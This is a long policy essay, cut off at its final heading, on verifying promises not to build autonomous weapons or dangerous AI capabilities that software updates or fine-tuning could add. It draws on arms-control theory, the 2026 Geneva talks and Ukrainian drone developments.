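# Verifying a promise not to build a capability that a software update could add

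## Why a software update defeats ordinary inspection

In arms control, verification means collecting and judging evidence about whether a party keeps its obligations. For most of the field's history, that evidence concerned large objects such as warships, missiles and uranium plants. A newer problem arises when a state or company may lawfully keep its equipment but promises not to add a dangerous capability that new software could provide.

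An agreement might permit remotely operated weapons, which are uncrewed and attack only when a human orders each attack over a communication link, but forbid autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. An inspector at an air base could examine an armed drone's control software and correctly find that the drone cannot fire without an operator's command. The next day, a technician could load a new version of the software that lets the same drone pick its own targets.

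Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that updating software is far quicker and easier than building another missile or enrichment plant. They consider intrusive inspection a weak option until states find a way to deal with updates made after inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, describes the same problem and concludes that inspections of systems that can be updated offer certainty only in the very short term. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack on its own.

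An inspection shows the state of a weapon on a single day, and how long that finding stays useful depends on how fast the weapon can change. The weapons covered by older arms control changed more slowly. Those agreements mainly limited clearly identifiable categories of weapon, which inspectors verified by detecting and counting, according to *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre on air power. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without providing for inspectors, since heavy guns, armour and a special way of building let intelligence services follow foreign shipyards from outside. American and Soviet satellites could monitor missile silos in much the same way. Uranium enrichment is harder to verify because one plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside.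 Even so, enrichment centrifuges stand in large linked groups, or cascades, and *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) contrasts these big, obvious indicators with autonomy, which resides mostly in code.

A *dormant capability* is one that existing hardware or models do not have now but could gain through new software or further training. *Conversion time* is the time from the first forbidden step to a usable forbidden capability. *Abstention* is keeping a promise not to build, prepare or use a named capability. The visible part of the conversion on the air base took an afternoon, but someone first had to write and test the targeting software. That work takes much longer, and most of it can happen in an office that no inspector has a reason to visit.

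### Three cases

A drone's *firmware* is the software on its chips that runs its motors, sensors, radio and weapon release. Owners routinely replace it to fix faults or add functions, so a new version is not in itself a sign of cheating. Kallenborn writes that lethal autonomy might even be "just a setting" on an otherwise remotely operated weapon. A drone's components don't show whether it chooses its own targets either. He notes that a drone may carry specialised AI chips, and machine vision for its final approach, and still leave the choice of target to a human. Two aircraft from the same production line can therefore differ in whether they comply with the agreement.

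Permitted and forbidden cyber tools are both software from the start. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) defines cyber weapons as applications of information technology designed to gain unauthorised access to computer systems, or to deny, degrade or disrupt them. An investment bank's security team may need the latest of these weapons to find holes in its own network. The paper's examples include Nmap, a free program that both attackers and defenders use to scan networks for weaknesses. A party that promises to build no attack tools will usually want to keep such tools for defence. Often the only difference between the two uses is whose network the operator targets and whether its owner agreed.

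The third case is an AI model that its developer has released to the public. A model consists largely of *weights*, numbers set during training that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an *open-weight model*. Developers often add *safeguards* meant to stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data to change what it does. Lamberth and Scharre observe that it spares the user the costly initial training. They also record how quickly trained models spread. Open equivalents of OpenAI's text model GPT-3 and its image model DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months, respectively, and Meta's LLaMA leaked onto a public message board although Meta had tried to limit access. Unlike in the other two cases, the developer can literally keep its promise while a stranger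 carries out the conversion.

In all three cases an inspector will at least want to know whether a file has changed since the last visit. The usual tool is a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from the file. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis in the King James Version into 64 characters. A small change to the text gives a very different code, and nobody can practically work back from the code to the text, so an inspector can keep the hash without holding the owner's secrets. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed. It doesn't show whether the file was harmless to begin with, or whether there is a second version that the inspector never saw.

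### Distinguishability and integration

Software is an extreme case of a more general problem, and Vaynman and Volpe give the most systematic account of it. Any agreement faces a trade-off, because it must give each side enough information to detect violations without exposing weaknesses a rival could exploit. The conflict is worst where states cannot see enough from outside and must admit visitors to facilities that house both prohibited and permitted work, according to *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks commentary on AI verification. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology largely determine how severe the trade-off is.

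*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's forbidden use from its permitted use. They judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and material, whereas some of the agents that have both peaceful and military uses in biology are microscopic.
- **Development pathway.** If civilian and military versions come out of the same equipment and techniques, a state can pursue one under cover of the other.
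- **Deployment pattern.** In the 1970s, space rockets stood on open pads with liquid fuel, while military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges.
- **Speed of conversion.** Slow conversion leaves rivals a long window in which to notice.

The attributes can conflict, and Vaynman and Volpe weigh them into a single score of high or low. A software update weakens the last attribute most, but it also weakens the others. The object looks the same before and after the update, and the developers of both versions may work in the same office.

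*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology, which affects how much an inspection may reveal. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread. An inspector who examines one class of drone may learn the weak points of other drones with similar parts, or see unrelated equipment in the same hangar. A visit to a civilian drone factory could show an adversary where to strike to stop wartime production, or reveal the design of an advanced power system to a competitor. Inspecting a nuclear power programme, by contrast, reveals little about a country's tanks.

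When a technology has low distinguishability, outsiders need closer access to tell what they are looking at, which creates a detection problem. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because closer access reveals more of what the host wants to keep secret. If a technology has both, increasing access makes detection easier but disclosure worse, and restricting access does the reverse. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

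*Dual Use Deception* tests the idea on 24 technologies, a list meant to cover everything that states have used as distinct weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. The list was checked against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed character over time, so the 24 yield 29 episodes, which the paper sorts as follows.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | What happened |
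|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2: rockets from 1970, space technology to 1970 | Agreements, with little hindrance from the technology |
| Low | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Intrusive inspection or a narrow ban in some, no agreement in others |
| High | High | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Agreements that relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections, apart from a few that victors imposed |
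| Low | High | 5: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, without verification measures |

Rockets make the best evidence, because missiles and space launchers became easier to tell apart while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme and its missiles. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space launchers had grown larger, and American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart in a 1971 estimate. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles. Satellites had also improved by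 then, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the estimate depended on visible differences between the rockets. In space technology, by contrast, peaceful and military uses became harder to tell apart. Once a spacecraft could dock with a satellite to either repair or wreck it, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, but that figure deserves some discount because they also devised the variables and scored them. They give chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons identical scores (hard to distinguish, niche in the military, widespread in civilian industry), yet they place chemical weapons in the row where inspection is feasible and biological weapons in the dead zone. This placement follows the treaties' outcomes more closely than it follows the scores. They also count motor vehicles as strong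 support, although their table records no agreement that states even considered. They hold other causes of failure constant and do not say that technology determines the result. The mechanism is still well documented in the archives on rockets and satellites, but the evidence for the dead zone comes from five episodes.

Two of those five, drones and cyber weapons, are covered here. Until 2006, military drones were easy to recognise because civilian models hardly existed and a Predator needed forward bases and data links. That year the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and federal agencies turned a Predator into a disaster-relief aircraft by removing its weapons and advanced sensors. By 2019 the regulator had issued more than 1.1 million commercial licences. Export controls from 1987, which cover aircraft able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres,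 applied to only 7 percent of drone systems by 2012. Cyber weapons have been in the dead zone since the first computer networks, and no agreement has ever forbidden their development.

Vaynman and Volpe limit the 24 to weapons and weapon platforms, which excludes AI models, but they expect AI to be at least as hard. Any sign of a military purpose would lie deep in the code, and inspecting that code could also expose many other systems. In a later chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they again place AI in the dead zone, and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable through verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. The rocket case makes this somewhat plausible, because there too the difference came from how engineers built and based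 the rockets. But nobody in the 1970s had set out to make missiles easier to recognise, whereas a cartel would have to persuade its members to make their military AI recognisable on purpose.

The theory needs one adjustment to fit these promises. Vaynman and Volpe score how easily military use can be distinguished from civilian use. For an autonomous weapon, the relevant distinction is within military use, between an aircraft that waits for an operator's order and one that does not. A Predator in 2000 was unmistakably military, but an observer could not have inferred from that who chose its targets. For verifying abstention, drones therefore probably had low distinguishability even in the years that the dataset codes as high.

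### Absence, preparation and use

A party that promises to abstain from a capability could be claiming that the capability is absent from everything it holds, that nobody under its control is preparing it, or that nobody is using it. These claims need different evidence, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) proposes that states forgo the development, testing, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. ICRAC considers it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option, but it proposes a tamper-proof system to verify, after an attack, that a human was in direct control. These positions are compatible because verifying how a weapon was used doesn't require showing that the autonomous option is absent.

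The absence of a capability is the hardest claim to establish, because the evidence has to cover every device and every copy of the software, and it is out of date once enough time has passed to convert a device. A drone's owner can truthfully say on Monday that the aircraft has no autonomous mode, even if an update could activate a dormant one the next day. For an open-weight model, the claim would also have to cover any capability that other people could add by training the weights further.

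Preparing to add a capability leaves traces outside the device. Engineers write code and fly tests, and training a model further takes computers and data. Kallenborn observes that an army must also fit an autonomous weapon into its doctrine, organisation and training, though outsiders learn of this only as far as the state is open about it. Such evidence can appear before the capability does, so it is the main source of any *warning margin*, the conversion time minus the time needed to detect the violation and respond. Some preparations are much easier to see than others. A test range for armed drones is a physical site that can be located, while a team adapting a network scanner for attack looks like any other group of programmers.

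Use is more often visible than a software update. A drone that reacts faster than a human could, or whose wreckage contains no means of receiving commands, gives investigators some evidence of autonomy. Kallenborn therefore wants arms control to shift from production and acquisition towards conduct in combat, and Vaynman and Volpe also see more promise in managing behaviour when a technology falls in the dead zone. They acknowledge that this means responding only after the damage is done. States might accept that for a single unlawful drone strike, but it is much harder to accept for a capability whose first use could be catastrophic.

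Good evidence about use does not establish the other claims either. Suppose a state fights a whole war with an operator ordering every drone attack, while a tested autonomous mode is stored on one of its servers. Honest records of the attacks would show that it never used that mode, but it would still have broken a promise not to build one.

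## Wording the promise so that it can be checked

A state can build autonomous weapons without using them, so the evidence an outsider needs depends on whether an agreement forbids building them or only using them. The wording also determines when conversion time starts, because it is measured from the first forbidden step. If an agreement forbids only the attack, a state can lawfully finish and test the weapon beforehand, and outsiders get no warning.

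For armed drones, negotiators could ban the aircraft, a software function, developing and testing that function, deploying it with military units, or using it in an attack.

| What the promise forbids | What an outsider could see | What the state gives up | What it could still do in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: any armed vehicle without a crew | Weapons on vehicles that have no room for a crew | All armed drones, including remotely operated ones | Hide vehicles, or keep weapons ready to attach to unarmed ones |
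| A software function: selecting and attacking targets without a human | Almost nothing from outside; the code, if the state shows it | Autonomous attack, and some secrecy about its software | Keep a second version and install it after the inspection |
| Developing and testing that function | Test ranges, large trials, sometimes budgets and recruitment | Research, and the option of converting quickly | Write code and run simulations in ordinary offices |
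| Deploying it with military units | Exercises, training and doctrine, but not which software a drone carries | Readiness to use it at once | Hold a finished version in storage |
| Using it in an attack | The attack, the wreckage and any record of who ordered it | Only the autonomous attacks themselves | Everything up to the first attack |

### From the aircraft to the order

A ban on the hardware is the simplest promise to check. Gubrud and Altmann write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that on-site inspections could easily verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because most have no room for a crew. A software update could not change whether a drone complied. But armed drones were already spreading in 2013, and armies have since come to depend on them. Software-driven drones account for 80 percent of strike missions in Ukraine, according to Small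 Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026). The ban would also be harder to verify now, because a soldier can arm a civilian quadcopter by attaching a grenade.

If remotely operated drones stay legal, the promise has to forbid a function rather than the drones themselves. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) divides an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging the target. Satellite navigation between waypoints automates part of the finding, which worries few people. The debate is mainly about automating selection and engagement. Sauer argues that because almost any weapon could gain these functions, defining and counting types of hardware, as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did, will not work here.

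Some states would also have to give up weapons they already own. Sauer's best example is the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar and then attacks it without human supervision. Ship and air defence systems such as Phalanx and Patriot can also fire without human input. In the early years of the United Nations talks, some governments tried to class such defences as "automatic" so that rules on autonomy would not cover them.

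If the promise forbids development and testing, a violation begins earlier, when outsiders might still notice it. Gubrud and Altmann expect that militarily powerful autonomous weapons will need extensive trials under full autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide. This is a judgement, and they cite no case in which anyone detected such a programme. It is most convincing for swarms meant to attack major weapon systems and much less so for a small drone that recognises one type of vehicle, because a test flight with an idle operator at the controls looks like a piloted flight.

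A ban on deployment adds little for drones, because the permitted and forbidden versions would be kept in the same place. It would mainly keep soldiers from training with the autonomous version. That has some value, since an army will use a weapon less well if it has never practised with it.

The narrowest promise is that a human will order each attack. Sauer considers this the counterpart of a ban on autonomous weapons, but the two need different evidence. A state can show that a human ordered a particular strike with one good record of it, without accounting for every copy of its software as a ban would require. Gubrud and Altmann propose a way to seal such records against later changes.

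How informative that record is depends on how an order is defined. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, classed a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator "selects" the targets, but Gubrud and Altmann criticise it for leaving unclear what selecting involves. An operator might have to pick out the target on a screen, or might only have to say "Go" when the machine displays a single group. Gubrud and Altmann suggest requiring one unmistakable action to select a target, wherever there is any ambiguity, and another to fire. They would also require the commander to hold fire unless he or she has enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment.

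A console can record both actions but not whether the commander thought independently, so the records would show no fault even if an operator approved every suggestion within a second.

### The obligations proposed in 2013

Gubrud and Altmann do not choose a single row of the table. Under the convention they propose, each state would accept three central obligations:

- not to develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer, broker the transfer of, or use weapon systems capable of autonomous target selection and engagement;
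- not to permit any machine under its jurisdiction to select targets and attack them autonomously;
- to ensure that, whenever a robotic weapon under its control uses force, lethal or not, a responsible and accountable human selects the target and decides to engage it.

States would also pass laws with penalties, declare the weapons they will destroy and the programmes they will end, and require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A treaty body would conduct consultations and inquiries, and a non-governmental monitor would work alongside it, as one already does for landmines and cluster munitions.

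The layers are useful because one can still work when another fails. If inspectors miss a hidden program, someone who worked on it may still report it, and an attack carried out without an order still breaks the third obligation.

The weak point of the convention Gubrud and Altmann propose is the word "capable". They want to keep remotely operated weapons legal, yet they accept that making one autonomous might soon take only new software. If "capable" covers whatever software could add, the convention bans the drones it is supposed to permit. If it covers only the software loaded today, a state could argue that a finished program on a nearby server is not a weapon system. A workable text would have to address dormant capability explicitly. It could forbid a disabled autonomous mode and a stored program for one, while permitting hardware that could run such a program. An inspector who found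 the program could then treat it as a violation without proving that anyone meant to install it.

Gubrud and Altmann would exempt strictly defensive systems, such as those that intercept missiles and artillery shells, when human safety is at stake and human reactions are too slow. An exempt system must protect a vehicle or place with people in it, operate under human supervision, and wait for a human decision until safety makes an automatic response imperative. It may never attack people on its own. Gubrud and Altmann think such exceptions would not make verification particularly difficult if the drafters define them narrowly. They seem right about a gun fixed to the deck of a ship, because an inspector can see its position and field of fire. Their view is more doubtful for the ban on development, because a state with exempt interceptors can lawfully employ engineers and run live trials of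 autonomous firing. It therefore has a ready explanation for much of the activity that was supposed to reveal a violation.

### The munition or the software that assigns targets

Suppose a command program picks a truck out of surveillance footage and sends its coordinates to a drone, which flies there and explodes. No human chose the truck, but a definition based only on what the drone does would not cover this system, because the program chose the target.

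In "Defining Autonomy", a 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the American Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons by what the munition does and overlooks the software directing it. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the brief, programs that combine sensor data, assign targets and schedule fire across hundreds of platforms already select and engage targets in practice. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, merges drone feeds, electronic warfare data and allied intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. Bondar and Mande are mainly concerned with winning wars and want the American government to own this software, but their point about the definition applies equally if the aim is to restrict the software.

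Diplomats in Geneva have moved towards the wider definition. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. On 4 September 2026 its group of governmental experts adopted a report with a new description of lethal autonomous weapon systems: any set of one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it.

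Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The international lawyer Aurel Sari explains the difference in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the older wording would have excluded the station. Under the new wording, a sensor may count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. In a network, the machines that spot, confirm and fire on a target may also change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

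The wider definition covers the strike on the truck, but an inspector would have to check a command network whose membership keeps changing instead of a list of aircraft. Few things would be more sensitive for an army to show. A duty that applies to each attack is therefore more attractive, because investigators would need to establish whether a person chose the truck, regardless of where the software ran.

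The experts' report also does not count a system as autonomous when the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target, or specific group of targets, and on the timing. In a United Nations transcript of the closing stage, In den Bosch explains that a specific group means one these people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and leave the system to find members of it, the system is still autonomous. One human decision could therefore cover strikes on a whole column of tanks, which is looser than requiring an order for each attack. An investigator would have to find out what the planners knew about the column beforehand.

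### Defining a weapon by its purpose

In the same statement, In den Bosch recorded that the group had considered defining these weapons by the purpose of their design or by their primary function, but had adopted neither proposal. The group's wording depends instead on what a system can do. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines weapons by purpose, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War.

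Article II of that convention classes all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement or protection against chemical attack. The exception applies only if the types and quantities of the chemicals are consistent with that purpose. The rule covers poisons that nobody had invented in 1993, so negotiators did not need a complete list. Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, the condition about types and quantities lets them check a factory's stocks against what its declared business needs.

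An equivalent rule for AI might forbid fine-tuning intended to give a model a named dangerous capability, and require the training data and tests to be consistent with a permitted purpose. The part about types would carry over fairly well. A company that says it is building a customer service assistant has no reason to train it on methods of breaking into networks. If an inspector could see the data, the mismatch would be evidence of a violation, even if the company had found a new technique that was not on any list.

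But a firm that defends networks has a legitimate reason to use the same data. Research on protection against chemical weapons likewise needs small amounts of real agents, so the Chemical Weapons Convention allows each state up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals. A limit on quantity would be much less effective for models, because a single copy of the weights can serve any number of users and is easy to duplicate. Negotiators could try to limit compute instead, but fine-tuning takes much less of it than the original training.

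The developer's purpose for an open-weight model does not bind a stranger who trains it further. A purpose rule would have to be enforced against the stranger through national criminal law, and someone would first have to find that person. The capability wording from Geneva would instead be too broad. If "capable" included whatever further training could add, publishing almost any strong model might break the promise.

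A purpose rule therefore suits a known company or laboratory that promises not to deliberately train a model for a forbidden task, provided it keeps records of its data and tests. The rule cannot show that models already in circulation lack the capability. It works better for the use of cyber tools, because purpose there depends largely on whether the network's owner agreed. A security firm can produce its client's written permission for each test, but no such document exists for a tool that nobody has used yet.

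### What states have agreed on autonomous weapons

No official text from Geneva contains a promise to abstain from autonomous weapons altogether. *Rolling text*, the 18 December 2025 draft by the expert group (the GGE on LAWS), prohibits using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits methods of warfare. It also prohibits using autonomous weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as that law requires. Other autonomous weapons remain lawful under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.

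The draft has no provision for verification by outsiders, such as inspections, declarations or a treaty body. Under the draft, states should review the legality of their own weapons, and review them again after modifications that significantly affect how the weapons identify, select and engage targets. Many software updates would count as such modifications. States must also have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. Any exchange of review practices with other states is voluntary.

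CCW bans normally have no compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on blinding lasers and on fragments invisible to X-rays have none, and that states regularly respect both bans. A ban on autonomy would be harder for states to respect, because armies expect far more military benefit from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers.

The September report gives verifiers even less to work with. The December draft had told states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. In den Bosch removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session of 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil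 regretted the deletion. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost its references to design, development and traceability, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The report still has measures on responsibility and accountability, but without traceability investigators would find it harder to establish who ordered an attack.

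Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. In den Bosch presented the result a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. He listed the description of the weapons, the applicable law, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but did not mention outside verification.

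The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. It endorsed the experts' elements and gave the group until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still undecided. The group will recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The fullest account of the decision is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference's final document and working papers.

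Most states wanted more. On 29 October, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted to call on the CCW's parties to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol within the year.

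The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the last night Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were removed from the text.

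The group meets again on 1 March 2027. Its mandate includes measures to help states implement the law, and a delegation could propose verification under that heading. But the group works by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties could block the proposal.

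## Drones: how close a fielded aircraft is to choosing its own targets

Russia and Ukraine are already flying AI-guided drones against each other while the Geneva group drafts its text. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). How much warning outsiders would get of a broken promise depends on what today's drones still lack to choose their own targets, and on whether that is hardware or software.

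The best evidence concerns *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how companies are automating these drones, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers.

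### From piloting to target selection

A basic FPV drone sends its camera picture to the pilot over a radio link and receives steering commands in return. A small circuit board, the flight controller, converts those commands into motor speeds. Nothing on board interprets the picture unless the drone also carries a separate computer, which can analyse the video and send its own commands to the flight controller.

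Armies want that computer because remote piloting often fails. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 percent. The signal can lag by two or three seconds, and hills can block it. Portable Russian jammers cut the link on the final approach, within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target.

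With *lock-on*, the pilot finds a truck in the drone's video and flips a switch. One program then tracks the truck while another flies the drone into it, even if jamming has cut the pilot's link to the drone. CSIS's interviewees put the success rate of such drones at around 70 to 80 percent. The drone is still a remotely operated weapon, because a human chose the truck and ordered the attack.

With *automatic target recognition*, the computer also searches for the target. A kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System can identify infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans, and lock on to them from a kilometre away. *«Знайшов – уразив»* (2026), a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, quotes a speaker who is delighted that the software can mark a target with a square before the human has noticed it. The weapon is still under human control if a human then confirms the target,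 but it becomes autonomous when the software attacks without waiting for confirmation.

| Step | What the human still does | What the drone needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted flight | Steers all the way to the target | Nothing beyond camera, flight controller and radio link |
| Lock-on | Chooses the target, then hands over the steering | An onboard computer, and sometimes a digital camera |
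| Recognition | Confirms a target that the software has found | A trained recognition model, and a computer fast enough to run it |
| Target selection | Launches the drone towards an area | Software that attacks without confirmation |

Lock-on is the only step that certainly needs a new part, and a ban on autonomous weapons would permit it. Once an army has installed the computer for lock-on, the remaining steps may need only software. Recognition may be an exception, because it takes more calculation than following one patch of the picture. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its engineers had made recognition run efficiently on very cheap hardware, but its automatic targeting was still in testing at the time.

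A drone can also fly itself a long way without choosing its target. Ukraine's long-range attack drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints by comparing the ground below with stored satellite data, but planners choose the target, such as a refinery or airfield, before take-off. Self-navigation matters for conversion mainly because it lets a drone reach an area where no pilot could control it.

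### Cheap add-on modules

The Fourth Law sells its lock-on computer for around $50 to $100 as a module with a camera and a small circuit board. The module fits between the rails that normally hold the front camera on common FPV drones. The company told CSIS that it had integrated the module with dozens of manufacturers and that soldiers were using it on the front line.

CSIS reports that ZIR's kit is about as big as a bar of soap but can take from several weeks to a month to integrate, because each new drone needs manual adjustment. "Each new drone" probably means each new model, since the company already has presets for standard quadcopters. Makers of fixed-wing drones also have to work out the weight balance and camera position themselves.

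Such drones were rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 with AI features, out of nearly 2 million drones in total. Russia has since made simple lock-on a standard feature of the Molniya, one of its most common attack drones, which initially cost about $300. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites reports of roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025 alone. The Molniya's homing software follows contrast and movement and does not classify the target. Turning the drone into a weapon that selects tanks would therefore require a recognition model and perhaps a better computer.

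The founder of The Fourth Law is open about wanting to combine lock-on, automatic bomb release and automatic targeting, so that a pilot only has to launch the drone and set a point on the map. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, the company could lawfully sell nearly every component of that system separately.

### Auterion's upgrade

The largest known group of drones that could change their behaviour through an update runs on technology from Auterion, a Swiss-American company. Its Skynode S is an onboard computer with software for locking on to targets and for flying without satellite navigation. When Auterion (2025) launched Nemyx, a program that coordinates drones from different manufacturers, it said any compatible drone could join a swarm "through a simple software upgrade". The company was then shipping more than 33,000 Skynode units to Ukraine and expected to pass 50,000 worldwide within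 six months, all able to receive Nemyx. According to an undated product page, Auterion's *Introducing Nemyx*, over 50,000 Skynode S units are already in service, and existing fleets will need no replacements or retraining.

These figures come from the seller, but reporting by the defence publisher Janes supports their scale. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with Skynode S to Ukraine's armed forces in July 2026. A defence source told Janes that the German government is paying for them. As delivered, the Shrikes are remotely operated weapons. The operator picks a target through the drone's camera, and the Shrike locks on and flies into it without further piloting.

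Flying in a swarm also doesn't require a drone to choose its own target. In a November 2025 exercise in Hawaii, an operator spotted and marked four vehicles, and a swarm of small quadcopters then attacked them without further control. Rozouvan (2026), in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, reports that Auterion has demonstrated at least 20 drones together. The "hundreds" in the headline comes from the company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier. Such claims warrant caution. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt, for example, has advertised swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that it has ever fielded one.

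The claim about the upgrade itself is more credible. Nemyx is an app for an operating system that the drones already run, and a live demonstration in Munich in December 2025 used ten aircraft from three manufacturers. Auterion can evidently change how a fleet attacks without changing its hardware. Nobody has shown publicly that an update for these drones removes the operator's choice of target, but the company advertises that Nemyx can identify and prioritise threats, which is much of what such an update would have to do.

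### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says that as early as 2024 his country tested drones that attacked without an operator choosing their targets. He told *New Scientist* at a Ukrainian embassy press event in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut and attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats his account. The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Crews later searched the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

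The account depends on a man who builds such weapons and wants Ukraine to allow them. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, presents it as a manufacturer's claim. *Line Crossed?* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes it as a confirmation but adds "if true". The drones recorded nothing for an operator, so even the crews who checked afterwards had to infer what had happened from what they found on the ground.

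Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, and its military says it follows international humanitarian law. Other officials at the embassy event indicated the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Neither account explains how the test fitted the existing rule, though officials may have granted an exception, or the rule may be newer than the test. In either case, a state that publicly requires human control appears to have allowed a live trial without it, and the public did not learn of the trial for two years.

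### Would large trials reveal the weapon?

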